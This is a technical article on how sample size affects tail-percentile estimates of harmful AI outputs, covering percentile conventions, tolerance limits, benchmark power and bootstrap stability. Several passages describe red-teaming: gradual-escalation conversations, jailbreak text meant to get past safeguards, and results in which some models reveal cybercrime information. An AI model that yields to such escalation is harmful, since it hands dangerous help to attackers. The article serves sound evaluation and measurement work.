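# Sample size and stability of tail-percentile estimates of harmful AI outputs

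## Sessions, harm rates and percentiles

A safety evaluation tests how readily an AI model causes or contributes to harm. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to release with it. Many evaluations report a single average, such as the share of replies that were harmful. An average can be low even when a few conversations go very badly, so an evaluator may also report an upper percentile, such as the level of harm that 95% of the test conversations do not exceed. At most one conversation in twenty lies above that level, so the estimate rests on few observations. Its reliability depends on the number of conversations, how the evaluator chose them, and what the evaluator assumes about the model.

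Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) distinguishes safety evaluations from tests of specific capabilities. A safety evaluation assesses the model's propensity, meaning whether its response to a request makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. The request may be malicious, or innocent but still risky, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The guide summarizes the assessment as one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" In a session-based evaluation, someone has to answer that question many times in one conversation.

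### How a session produces a harm rate

A session is one complete test run of a model, usually a conversation or an agent task (a job the model carries out in several steps with software tools). It begins with a prompt or a scenario. The evaluator may then follow a fixed script or have a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, as researchers have done in audits of mental-health chatbots. The tested model produces a series of outputs, each a single reply or action. A judge, either a person or another model, labels every output harmful or not, and any mistakes by the judge affect the result.

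A session's harm rate is the fraction of its outputs that are harmful. A session with 3 harmful outputs out of 20 has a harm rate of 15%.

An evaluation of 100 sessions with 20 outputs each has 2,000 labelled outputs. Each session's harm rate is its number of harmful outputs divided by 20, so it is always a multiple of 5%. The evaluator has 100 of these rates to summarise.

This example uses sessions of equal length for simplicity, but session lengths in real evaluations often vary. If an agent finishes its task in two steps and one is harmful, its session harm rate is 50%. A conversation with ten harmful replies out of twenty has the same rate, but the agent's rate is based on much less evidence. When lengths vary, the mean of the session harm rates can also differ from the harmful share of all outputs pooled together, though the two are equal in this example.

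Some simulated users can rewind a conversation and try another approach when the model refuses, so a session can have several branches. If only the first of three branches contains harm, the session counts as harmful under an "any branch" rule, harmless under a "last branch" rule, and one third harmful if the evaluator averages over branches. The evaluator has to choose a rule before computing any percentile, and the choice can change the percentile considerably.

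### The percentile and its neighbours

Let F(x) be the share of sessions whose harm rate is x or lower. The percentile for a fraction p is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p, and for P95, p is 0.95. To find a percentile from n sessions, the evaluator sorts the rates from smallest to largest, multiplies n by p, rounds up to a whole number, and takes the rate at that rank. With 100 sessions the rank is 95, so P95 is the 95th smallest session harm rate, and five sessions rank above it.

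The definition applies both to the 100 sessions the evaluator ran and to the much larger population of sessions the same procedure could have generated. The P95 of the 100 sessions is an estimate of the population's P95, which nobody observes.

Two invented models show how P95 differs from other summaries. Model A produces one harmful output in every session. Model B produces none in 92 sessions, and in the other eight its harm rates are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%. Each model produces 100 harmful outputs out of 2,000.

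| Statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean session harm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of sessions with any harm | 100% | 8% |
| P95 | 5% | 50% |
| Tail average, worst 5% of sessions | 5% | 76% |
| Maximum | 5% | 90% |

Judged by the mean alone, the models are equally safe. Model A is far worse by the share of sessions with any harm, while Model B is worse in the last three rows. All the rows are correct. If a single output can do all the damage, as with working instructions for a weapon, the share of sessions with any harm is probably the most important measure. If damage builds up with repetition, as when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user's delusion, a user is worse off in one of Model B's bad sessions than in any of Model A's sessions.

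The maximum is the largest session harm rate observed. It depends on the size of the evaluation as well as on the model, because adding sessions can raise it but never lower it. A maximum from 100 sessions is therefore not comparable to one from 1,000, even for the same model. The sample P95 estimates a fixed population value, and it tends to get closer to that value as more sessions from the same procedure are added.

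The tail average, which finance calls conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean harm rate among the worst sessions. For the worst 5% of 100 sessions, it is the mean of the five highest rates, which for Model B are 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%. (With 50 sessions, the worst 5% would be two and a half sessions, so the third-worst session usually gets half weight.) Unlike P95, the tail average depends on how high the harm rates above the percentile are. If every output in Model B's five worst sessions were harmful, the tail average would rise from 76% to 100% and the mean from 5% to 6.2%, while P95 would stay at 50%.

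P95 can miss more than that. A third model, Model C, also produces 100 harmful outputs, but they make up every output in five sessions. The mean is still 5%, and the tail average and the maximum are both 100%. But P95 is 0%, because the 95th smallest rate belongs to a harmless session. If one more session had contained harmful outputs, P95 would have been above 0%.

### Software conventions

Model C's percentile also depends on the software used, because statistical packages define the percentile of a finite sample differently. Some return an observed value, while others interpolate by taking a weighted average of the two values on either side of a fractional rank. By default, NumPy and R use the rank 1 + (n − 1)p, which is 95.05 for the 95th percentile of 100 sessions. Excel's PERCENTILE.EXC function uses (n + 1)p, or 95.95. SAS by default takes the midpoint of two neighbouring values when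 np is a whole number, as it is here.

| Convention | Rank | Model B's P95 | Model C's P95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed value | 95 | 50% | 0% |
| NumPy and R default | 95.05 | 50.5% | 5% |
| SAS default | midpoint of 95 and 96 | 55% | 50% |
| Excel PERCENTILE.EXC | 95.95 | 59.5% | 95% |

For Model B, the four answers span almost ten percentage points. For Model C, they range from 0% to 95% on the same data. The spread is this wide because the 95th and 96th rates are far apart. The conventions nearly agree when neighbouring values are close together, as they usually are near the middle of a large sample. In the upper tail of a harm distribution, observations are sparse and the gaps can be large, so two teams using different conventions may report P95 values for the same model that differ by more than the two models they are comparing.

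No convention is correct for every purpose. The observed value comes from a real session that the evaluator can read, whereas no session of 20 outputs can have a harm rate of 50.5%. But the observed value changes in jumps. An evaluator who reports P95 should state the convention and check whether another one would change the conclusion. The running example uses the 95th smallest rate.

### Other quantities with the same name

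"The 95th percentile" can also refer to a percentile across queries rather than session harm rates, as in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A language model can give different outputs to the same query, so each query has an elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour in question. A query that produces a harmful answer in 1 of every 100 samples over the long run has an elicitation probability of 0.01. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01, including queries that the model refuses nearly every time.

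They write Q(n) for the threshold that the top 1/n of queries reach or exceed. The 99th percentile is then Q(100), a rough guide to the worst query to expect among 100, and the 95th percentile is Q(20). From these thresholds Jones and colleagues derive measures that resemble the session statistics above. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and so a kind of maximum. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen cut-off. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of n queries once:

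1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Small probabilities add up quickly in this formula. If 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.001, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

To estimate an elicitation probability, the evaluator samples the same query many times or calculates the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, as Jones and colleagues did in most of their experiments. A session harm rate instead comes from 20 outputs that each answer a different context, because the context includes everything written so far, and the model answers each context only once. A P95 of 1% is ordinary across queries, but across observed sessions of 20 outputs it can only come from interpolation, because the smallest rate above zero is 5%.

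The third use of the term concerns severity. Instead of a yes or no, the judge may give each output a score, say from 0 for harmless to 10 for catastrophic, and the evaluator may report the 95th percentile of all the scores. In the running example, that is the 1,900th smallest of 2,000 scores. Models A, B and C each have 1,900 harmless outputs, so this percentile is 0 for all of them, however severe the other 100 outputs are. A higher percentile would reflect the severity of those outputs, but it still wouldn't distinguish the three models, because they differ only in which sessions the harmful outputs came from, and pooling the outputs discards that information.

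### Why evaluators look at the tail and at whole conversations

The main reason to look at the tail is scale. Jones and colleagues note that an evaluation typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Behaviour too rare to appear in a test can therefore appear in use, even if users' queries are no more dangerous than the test queries. If a service handled a million conversations a day, and they resembled the test sessions, up to 50,000 would be worse than P95. P95 is a modest choice of percentile by this reasoning. Jones and colleagues argue that a developer expecting a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query. A sample of 100 sessions would contain something that rare only by luck.

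The argument for testing whole conversations is that some failures take time to develop. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a passage of Anthropic's guide, which says that people draw harmful information out of a model by gradual escalation and that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes an example from the guide in which a user builds up a romance scam step by step, presenting it as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless alone, and a test made of single prompts would miss the intention to target vulnerable people, which becomes visible only across the conversation.

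Business Standard reports that Anthropic uses one AI model to simulate the user and respond to the tested model's answers, instead of relying entirely on conversations written in advance. This makes the test more realistic. Repeated runs of the same scenario can also develop differently, so a single run shows only one of many possible outcomes.

Other developers take a similar view of test length. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats evaluations as proxies because nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter. It lists longer interactions among the areas where the company is working to expand coverage.

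Anthropic's advice on scoring, however, differs from the approach behind a tail percentile. According to Business Standard, the model fails a simulated conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This is the "any harm" row of the table above, under which Model A fails 100 sessions and Model B fails eight. The rule suits harms that a single reply can cause. But it reduces each session to a pass or a fail, so P95 shows only whether more than five of the 100 sessions failed. An evaluator who wants to know how bad the failed sessions are also needs to record each session's count of harmful outputs or a severity score.

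The guide's other recommendation relevant to percentiles is to report uncertainty, so that readers can tell a real improvement from statistical noise. Ryan lists this among three steps that Anthropic wants developers to put first, along with defining what they want to measure before they test and validating AI graders against human judgment. Ryan mentions no sample size or method for calculating the uncertainty. Textbook formulas exist for a mean, but a tail percentile needs more care because so few sessions determine it. If three of Model B's eight harmful sessions had happened to be harmless, the mean would have fallen from 5% to between 2.5% and 3.8%, depending on which three, while P95 would have fallen from 50% to 0%.

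## How many sessions a percentile needs

A few chance results moved Model B's P95 from 50% to 0%. An evaluator can calculate limits on the true P95 from the sorted harm rates without knowing the shape of their distribution. The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent draws from the same procedure. Sessions that share a prompt or a simulated user are usually not independent, so an evaluation built from them needs more sessions than the calculation gives.

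### Counting the sessions above the true P95

Let Q be the true P95, the value the evaluator would find with unlimited sessions. Each session has about a 5% chance of having a harm rate above Q. With n independent sessions, the number above Q follows a binomial distribution with mean 0.05n and standard deviation √(n × 0.05 × 0.95). For 100 sessions, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.2.

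Q is unknown, so the evaluator can't count the sessions above it, but the binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible count. Exactly five sessions fall above Q in 18% of evaluations. The count is between two and ten in 95.1% of evaluations, zero or one in 3.7%, and eleven or more in 1.1%.

The calculation does not depend on the shape of the harm distribution. *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals*, a textbook chapter, calls an interval "distribution-free" when its coverage, meaning how often it contains the true value, is the same for any underlying distribution. The argument also works for other percentiles. *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles*, from a medical statistics textbook, starts from the same binomial count with a general fraction q in place of 0.95.

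When harm rates come in steps of 5%, many sessions can have a harm rate of exactly Q, leaving fewer than 5% of sessions above it. An interval that includes its endpoints still contains Q with at least the probability given by the binomial calculation.

### From ranks to an interval

In about 95% of evaluations, between two and ten of the 100 sessions have harm rates above Q, the true P95. The 90th smallest rate is then at or below Q, because at most ten rates are above it, and the 99th smallest is above Q, because at least two are. These two rates therefore bracket the true P95.

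| Model | 90th smallest | 95th smallest (reported P95) | 99th smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Model B | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For Model B, 100 sessions are compatible with a true P95 anywhere from 0% to 80%, and for Model C they are compatible with any value. Model A's interval is a single value because all its sessions gave the same result. If its true P95 were above 5%, more than one session in twenty would exceed 5%, and the chance of seeing no such session in 100 would be below 0.6%.

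With 1,000 sessions, the bracketing ranks are about 937 and 964. As a share of the sample, the interval shrinks from 90%–99% to 93.7%–96.4%. Ten times as many sessions make it about three times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Narrowing the interval to 94%–96% takes about 1,800 sessions.

Another form of the same result shows how far a sample percentile can be from the population percentile it estimates. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that the share of the population between two ranked observations follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, regardless of the population's shape. For the share below the 95th smallest of 100 rates, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 88.7% to 97.8%, so what an evaluator reports as P95 could easily be the model's P89 or P98.

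The number of sessions needed to estimate a percentile is inversely proportional to the share of sessions above it. An evaluator who wants an average of five sessions above the true percentile needs 100 sessions for P95, 500 for P99 and 5,000 for P99.9. If the evaluator runs only 100 sessions, there is a 37% chance that even the worst one is no higher than the true P99.

### Wilks's minimum sample

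Sometimes the evaluator only needs an upper limit, a harm rate that the true percentile probably does not exceed. The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out the smallest sample needed to set one in 1941. He developed such limits, called tolerance limits, after industry asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced parts.

Take the largest observed harm rate as the upper limit. It fails only if every session lies at or below the true percentile. For a percentile at fraction p, one session does so with probability p, and n independent sessions all do so with probability pⁿ. The maximum therefore exceeds the percentile with probability 1 − pⁿ. Setting this to at least 95% and solving for n gives

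n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For P95 the right-hand side is 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 sessions. To use the second-largest rate instead, the evaluator needs enough sessions to have a 95% chance that at least two have rates above the percentile.

| Percentile | Sessions needed if the limit is the largest rate | If it is the second-largest rate |
|---|---|---|
| P95 | 59 | 93 |
| P99 | 299 | 473 |
| P99.9 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

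The formula can also be solved for the percentile when the number of sessions is fixed, as *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) notes. If an evaluator already has 100 sessions, the maximum is an upper bound on P97 with 95% confidence.

The limits are somewhat cautious because ranks have to be whole numbers. With 92 sessions, the evaluator still has to use the highest rate, which gives 99.1% confidence rather than 95%. With 100 sessions, the second-highest rate is enough and gives 96.3% confidence. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) treats this as a major limitation of Wilks's method, because the limits are often more extreme than they need to be, especially in small samples.

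Nuclear engineers have the most experience with the 59-run rule. They use it to show that a simulated reactor accident stays within safety limits, and each simulation can take a lot of computation. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity in nuclear engineering to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. But Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the maximum tends to overstate the 95th percentile substantially. Under the formula, the largest of 59 values lies above the population's 98.8th percentile half the time.

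The maximum is also unstable. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a simulation that drew a first sample of 59 values and then 1,000 more samples of the same size. The maximum of the first sample was about 45, and 234 of the later samples had a higher maximum. That frequency implies that the first maximum was near the population's P99.5, so it was already a very cautious limit on P95. Before seeing either result, a developer who runs a 59-session evaluation twice on an unchanged model has about a one-half chance of getting a higher maximum the second time.

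Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, found that an upper limit set by the largest value in a sample fluctuated as much as the uncertainty it was meant to cover, and recommended using the third-largest value or a lower one. For P95, using the third-largest value takes 124 sessions. A sample of 59 sessions is the smallest that supports a 95% upper limit on P95, but it is a poor basis for estimating P95 or comparing two models.

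### When no session contains harm

Many evaluations of well-behaved models find no harmful output, but some share q of all possible sessions could still contain harm. The chance of n clean sessions is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on q is the largest value for which this chance is still at least 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n (the rule of three). After 100 clean sessions, the limit is about 3%.

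Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to their test of a method that makes a language model decline questions it is likely to get wrong. They saw no breach of the error limit in 500 resampled trials, and report that a true breach rate of up to about 0.6% would be consistent with that result.

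The rule of three comes from the same equation as Wilks's formula, by which 59 clean sessions put the share of harmful sessions below 5% with 95% confidence. The rule limits how many sessions contain any harm, but a tail percentile also depends on how much harm those sessions contain. After 100 clean sessions, the true P97 is 0% with 95% confidence. Up to 3% of sessions could still be harmful in every output, which would make the true P99 100%.

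The rule also does not apply once any session contains harm. The general method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives exact binomial limits for a proportion. Eight of Model B's 100 sessions contained harm, so the interval for the true share is 3.5% to 15.2%. Since the true share could be below 5%, the true P95 could be 0%, which matches the lower end of the rank interval.

The rule of three should be applied to sessions rather than outputs, because the outputs in one session share a context and are not independent trials. An evaluation with 2,000 outputs, all harmless, therefore doesn't justify an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

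### The standard error of a percentile

Ranks give an interval for data the evaluator already has. To plan an evaluation, a formula for the standard error is more convenient. For large n, the variance of a sample percentile is approximately

p(1 − p) / (n f(Q)²)

The term f(Q) is the density of sessions near the percentile, or the share of all sessions per unit of harm rate around Q. The rest of the formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the binomial standard deviation of the fraction of sessions at or below Q across evaluations. For P95 and 100 sessions, it is 2.2 percentage points. Dividing by f(Q) converts this variation in rank into variation in harm rate. A shift of two ranks changes the harm rate more when sessions near the percentile are sparser.

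Suppose a model's true P95 is 50%, and 2% of its sessions have harm rates between 45% and 55%, spread evenly. The density at P95 is then 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. With 100 sessions, the standard error of P95 is √(0.05 × 0.95/100)/0.2 ≈ 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. Four times as many sessions would halve it. Reducing it to 2 points would take nearly 3,000 sessions.

If harm rates followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at P95 would be 0.103/σ, and the standard error of P95 would be 2.11σ/√n, compared with σ/√n for the mean. Because the standard error falls with the square root of n, estimating P95 as precisely as the mean would take 2.11², or about 4.5, times as many sessions. The multiple would be about 14 for P99 and about 88 for P99.9.

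Harm rates rarely follow a normal distribution. Most sessions with a safe model contain no harm and a few contain a lot, which gives a long, thin upper tail. For an exponential distribution, which has such a tail, estimating P95 takes 19 times as many sessions as estimating the mean with the same precision. The figure of 4.5 is therefore best treated as optimistic.

The formula assumes a smooth distribution, but the harm rates of 20-output sessions can only be multiples of 5%. The evaluator also has to estimate f(Q) from the few sessions near the percentile, and Model B has only three between 40% and 60%. In a guide to percentile intervals, the University of Virginia Library describes their standard errors as "very tricky" to calculate and offers the binomial argument as an alternative. Bootstrap intervals also avoid estimating the density, because they resample the observed sessions. At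 n = 100, the rank interval is safer, and the variance formula is more useful for judging roughly how large the next evaluation should be.

### Harms too rare for a benchmark

An evaluation needs thousands of sessions to estimate P99.9. Catastrophic harms may occur in far fewer than one in a thousand sessions, and Kaur argues that for some of them, no benchmark of feasible size can provide useful evidence of safety.

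Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the first, it produces harm at an elevated rate p. Under the second, it does so at an acceptable rate, set at half of p in the main examples. A clean result in n independent trials is less likely under the first hypothesis, by the factor

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The evaluator's odds of elevated risk after the test are the prior odds multiplied by this factor. If p is 1% and 100 trials are clean, the factor is 0.60, so an evaluator who began with even odds would still put the probability of elevated risk at about 38%. At that rate, halving the odds takes 138 clean trials and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so at a rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, halving the odds takes 138,629.

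Kaur then caps the feasible number of trials at 100,000. With that cap, a clean result can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, falls below that rate, because the true rates are contested and mostly unmeasured.

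The number of trials needed depends on the standard of evidence as much as on the rate of harmful outputs. Kaur bases that standard on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying release unnecessarily, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, a test with no harmful outputs must cut those odds to a hundredth. That takes 915 trials at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

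The result depends on a fixed scoring rule, approximately independent trials, benchmark prompts that do not respond to the model, and the trial budget. The budget is the easiest of these to dispute. A developer who could run ten million automated trials would move the boundary to about one in seven million, although rarer harms would still need proportionally more trials. A judge that also flags borderline answers would raise the measured rate and could bring a category above the boundary, but the clean result would then apply to a broader class of outputs.

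Adaptive testing is the larger exception. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-team campaign, in which testers try to provoke harm and adjust to the model's answers. The campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. By that reasoning, 100 sessions with a simulated user are 100 trials, not 2,000. Kaur says the most important open question for the argument is whether adaptive methods can avoid the 1/p growth. Extrapolating from more common behaviour, as Jones and colleagues do, might also avoid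 it, but requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites against these requirements. Those named include:

| Suite | Test items |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 |
| HarmBench | 400 |
| AdvBench | 520 |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 |

If a model's true harm rate is 1%, a benchmark needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harmful answers below 5%. All eight suites except XSTest are large enough. At a rate of 0.1%, a benchmark needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites has that many. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time.

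Comparing two models is even harder. Kaur calculated each suite's power, here the chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench. Reaching the conventional 80% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

The audit is a calculation from sample sizes and assumed harm rates, and it does not measure the quality of the suites. Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things: XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. These differences don't affect the conclusion about rare harms, because the suites are too small regardless of what they measure.

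### Bounding failure over a chosen set of conversations

As Kaur points out, a clean benchmark also provides no evidence about prompts unlike those it contains. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, address this by first specifying a population of conversations and then sampling from it at random. Their method, C3LLM, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), gives limits on the probability that a conversation from that population ends in a catastrophic answer.

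The researchers took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote milder questions on related subjects, and the researchers kept 100 of them. A graph connects questions with similar meanings, and a conversation is a sequence of questions drawn from it according to fixed probabilities. The first set of rules draws questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to get past a model's safeguards. The second follows connected questions, and the third is a stricter version of the second that must end on a question close to the harmful goal. The fourth moves towards the goal when the tested model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

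For each goal and each set of rules, the researchers sampled 50 conversations. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a conversation counted as a failure if any answer revealed the harmful information. They calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of failure. The table gives the median lower and upper limits for three of the six models on the cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Connected questions ending near the goal |
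|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6% to 31.4% | 30.9% to 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b did worse when the conversation led up to the goal, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse with random questions and jailbreaks. A model's failure probability therefore depends on which conversations are chosen. Fixed tests can also understate it. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and rules. It exceeded the failure rate on a fixed set of multi-turn conversations by that much in 22 combinations. Wang and colleagues caution that these baselines are not directly comparable with their limits.

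The method's main advantage is that its conversations are independent by design, since a computer draws each one afresh from known probabilities. Its precision is modest because it uses only 50 conversations. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is 7.1%. The method also produces 272 intervals for each model, of which up to about 14 would miss the true probability at 95% confidence. The guarantee assumes that GPT-4o's judgments are correct and covers only conversations generated by the chosen rules, which real attackers may not follow.

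C3LLM scores each conversation as a pass or a failure, so it bounds a probability rather than a percentile. If it recorded a harm rate for each session instead, the rank method would give an interval for P95 over the specified population from the same random draws. However, 50 draws are too few for Wilks's upper limit.

*BEAVER* (2025) comes closer to estimating a percentile. Its method calculates limits on the probability of a harmful output for each prompt and counts the prompt as risky if that probability is above a threshold. In a privacy test with 300 sampled prompts, the threshold was a 10% chance that the model would output an address from a leaked set of emails. For each of five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the specified population were risky, with 95% confidence. Equivalently, every percentile of leak probability above the 58th, taken across prompts, exceeds 10%. The intervals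 for the five models overlapped, so 300 prompts were not enough to show that any of them leaked less than the others.

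## Testing stability by bootstrap resampling

Repeating a 100-session evaluation many times would show directly how much its P95 varies, but few evaluators can do this. Bootstrap resampling imitates the repetitions by drawing sessions with replacement from those already run and recomputing the percentile each time. For a single P95, it adds little to the binomial interval in the previous section. It is more useful for quantities that have no such interval, including a tail average, the gap between two models, and the chance that a release decision would change.

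### The procedure

For an evaluation of n sessions, the steps are:

1. Draw n sessions at random from the n observed sessions, with replacement. Some sessions will come up several times and others not at all.
2. Sort the harm rates of the drawn sessions and take the one at rank 0.95n, rounded up. This is the resampled P95.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Textbooks call the number of repetitions B, and 1,000 and 10,000 are common choices.
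4. Sort the resampled values. The range from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile is the 95% bootstrap interval, and their standard deviation is the bootstrap standard error.

The evaluator redraws whole sessions, so the 20 outputs of each session stay together. If sessions share a prompt or a simulated user, the evaluator needs to redraw them together as a group.

Suppose six of ten sessions are harmless and the other four have harm rates of 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. With ten sessions P95 is the maximum, so this example uses P90, the ninth smallest rate, which is 30%. The sessions are numbered from 1 to 10 in order of harm rate. A first resample might consist of sessions 7, 2, 10, 4, 10, 1, 8, 3, 7 and 5. Sorted, their rates are five zeros, 5%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 60%. The resampled P90 is 60% because the worst session was drawn twice and its rate fills the top two ranks. A second resample might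 consist of sessions 3, 9, 6, 1, 8, 8, 2, 5, 4 and 7. The worst session is missing, and the resampled P90 falls to 10%.

### Exact results without simulation

For a percentile, the evaluator can skip the random draws altogether. With 100 sessions, the resampled P95 is at or below the k-th smallest observed rate when at least 95 of the 100 draws come from the k lowest sessions. Each draw does so with probability k/100, which gives

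P(resampled P95 ≤ k-th smallest rate) = P(binomial(100, k/100) ≥ 95)

The probability first exceeds 2.5% at k = 89, where it rises from 1.5% to 3.0%, so the lower end of the 95% interval is the 89th smallest rate. It first exceeds 97.5% at k = 98, where it rises from 91.9% to 98.5%, so the upper end is the 98th smallest. The distribution-free interval ran from the 90th to the 99th, one rank higher at each end. The formula requires the observed-value convention. For an interpolated percentile, simulation is easier.

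The formula gives the whole distribution of the resampled P95. For Model B, which had 92 harmless sessions and eight with harm rates between 30% and 90%, it is:

| Resampled P95 | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0% |
| 30% | 11.2% |
| 40% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 17.5% |
| 60% | 17.2% |
| 70% | 13.1% |
| 80% | 8.0% |
| 90% | under 0.1% |

The reported value of 50% appears in fewer than one resample in five. The 95% interval runs from 0% to 80%, and the standard error is 25 percentage points. Model C produced only harmful outputs in five sessions and none in the other 95. Its P95 is 0% in 62% of resamples and 100% in the other 38%. Model A's P95 is 5% in every resample because all its sessions had that rate.

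These exact figures also show that the number of resamples matters little. A simulation of Model B with 1,000 resamples would estimate the 18.0% in the first row with a standard error of 1.2 points, and 10,000 resamples would reduce that to 0.4. With 1,000, roughly one simulation in seven would put the lower end of the interval at the 90th smallest rate instead of the 89th, and with 10,000 almost none would. More resamples bring the simulation closer to the exact answer, but that answer is a standard error of 25 points, which only more sessions can reduce. Readers therefore can't judge whether an evaluation was large enough from a statement that the evaluator "used 10,000 bootstrap samples".

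### Stability curves

To see whether a smaller evaluation would have done, the evaluator can draw fewer than 100 sessions in each resample and plot how much P95 varies at each size. The plot is a stability curve. The same binomial argument gives the values for Model B:

| Sessions drawn | 95% range of P95 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 90% | 36 points |
| 20 | 0% to 80% | 32 points |
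| 50 | 0% to 80% | 29 points |
| 100 | 0% to 80% | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 40% to 70% | 8 points |

The curve falls slowly up to 100 sessions, partly because P95 corresponds to a different rank at each small sample size. It is the highest rate among ten sessions, the second-highest among 20, and the third-highest among 50.

The last row comes from drawing 1,000 times from the 100 sessions that were actually run. This treats those 100 as the entire population, in which exactly 8% of sessions contain harm and no harm rate exceeds 90%. The binomial limits in the previous section allowed a true P95 of 0%, but the resampled range excludes it because the method cannot represent that uncertainty. With 100,000 draws, the resampled P95 would always be 50% or 60%. The row projects how precise a 1,000-session evaluation would be if the population looked like the first 100 sessions, which can help in planning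 the next evaluation but is not evidence about this one.

Drawing without replacement is misleading in a different way, because the variation always falls to zero when the subset is as large as the pool. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) describes a stability check for a robot-control system built on a language model. The researchers had 50 runs for each of 54 task variants, 2,700 in all. For every size from 1 to 50, they drew that many runs per variant without replacement, recomputed the overall score, and repeated this 10,000 times. Small subsets gave a similar score on average, though individual subsets varied by several points. At 50, every subset is the full pool, so the researchers say that the band of scores "collapses at 50 by construction". With a pool of 20 runs per variant, the variation would have reached zero at 20.

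A numerical stopping rule can fail in the same way. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a self-audit by researchers who had a language model infer the structure of prompts and tested how many reruns the result needed to settle. They checked whether the running average was within a set tolerance of the average of all the reruns. The last rerun always passes that test because the two averages are then equal, and this accounted for 48 of their 98 cases. Their code also treated the tolerance as absolute, while their documentation described it as relative. One reading gave 80 stable cases and the other gave 50. The researchers decline to recommend any fixed number of reruns.

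Stability curves are better established for averages than for tail percentiles. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy across runs was between 5 and 15 percentage points. One of the sets, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds more than three points. They also plotted the variance of the mean accuracy on AIME'24 when averaging over 1 to 10 runs. The variance was extreme for one run, still large for two and much smaller by ten, and they propose ten runs as a minimum standard.

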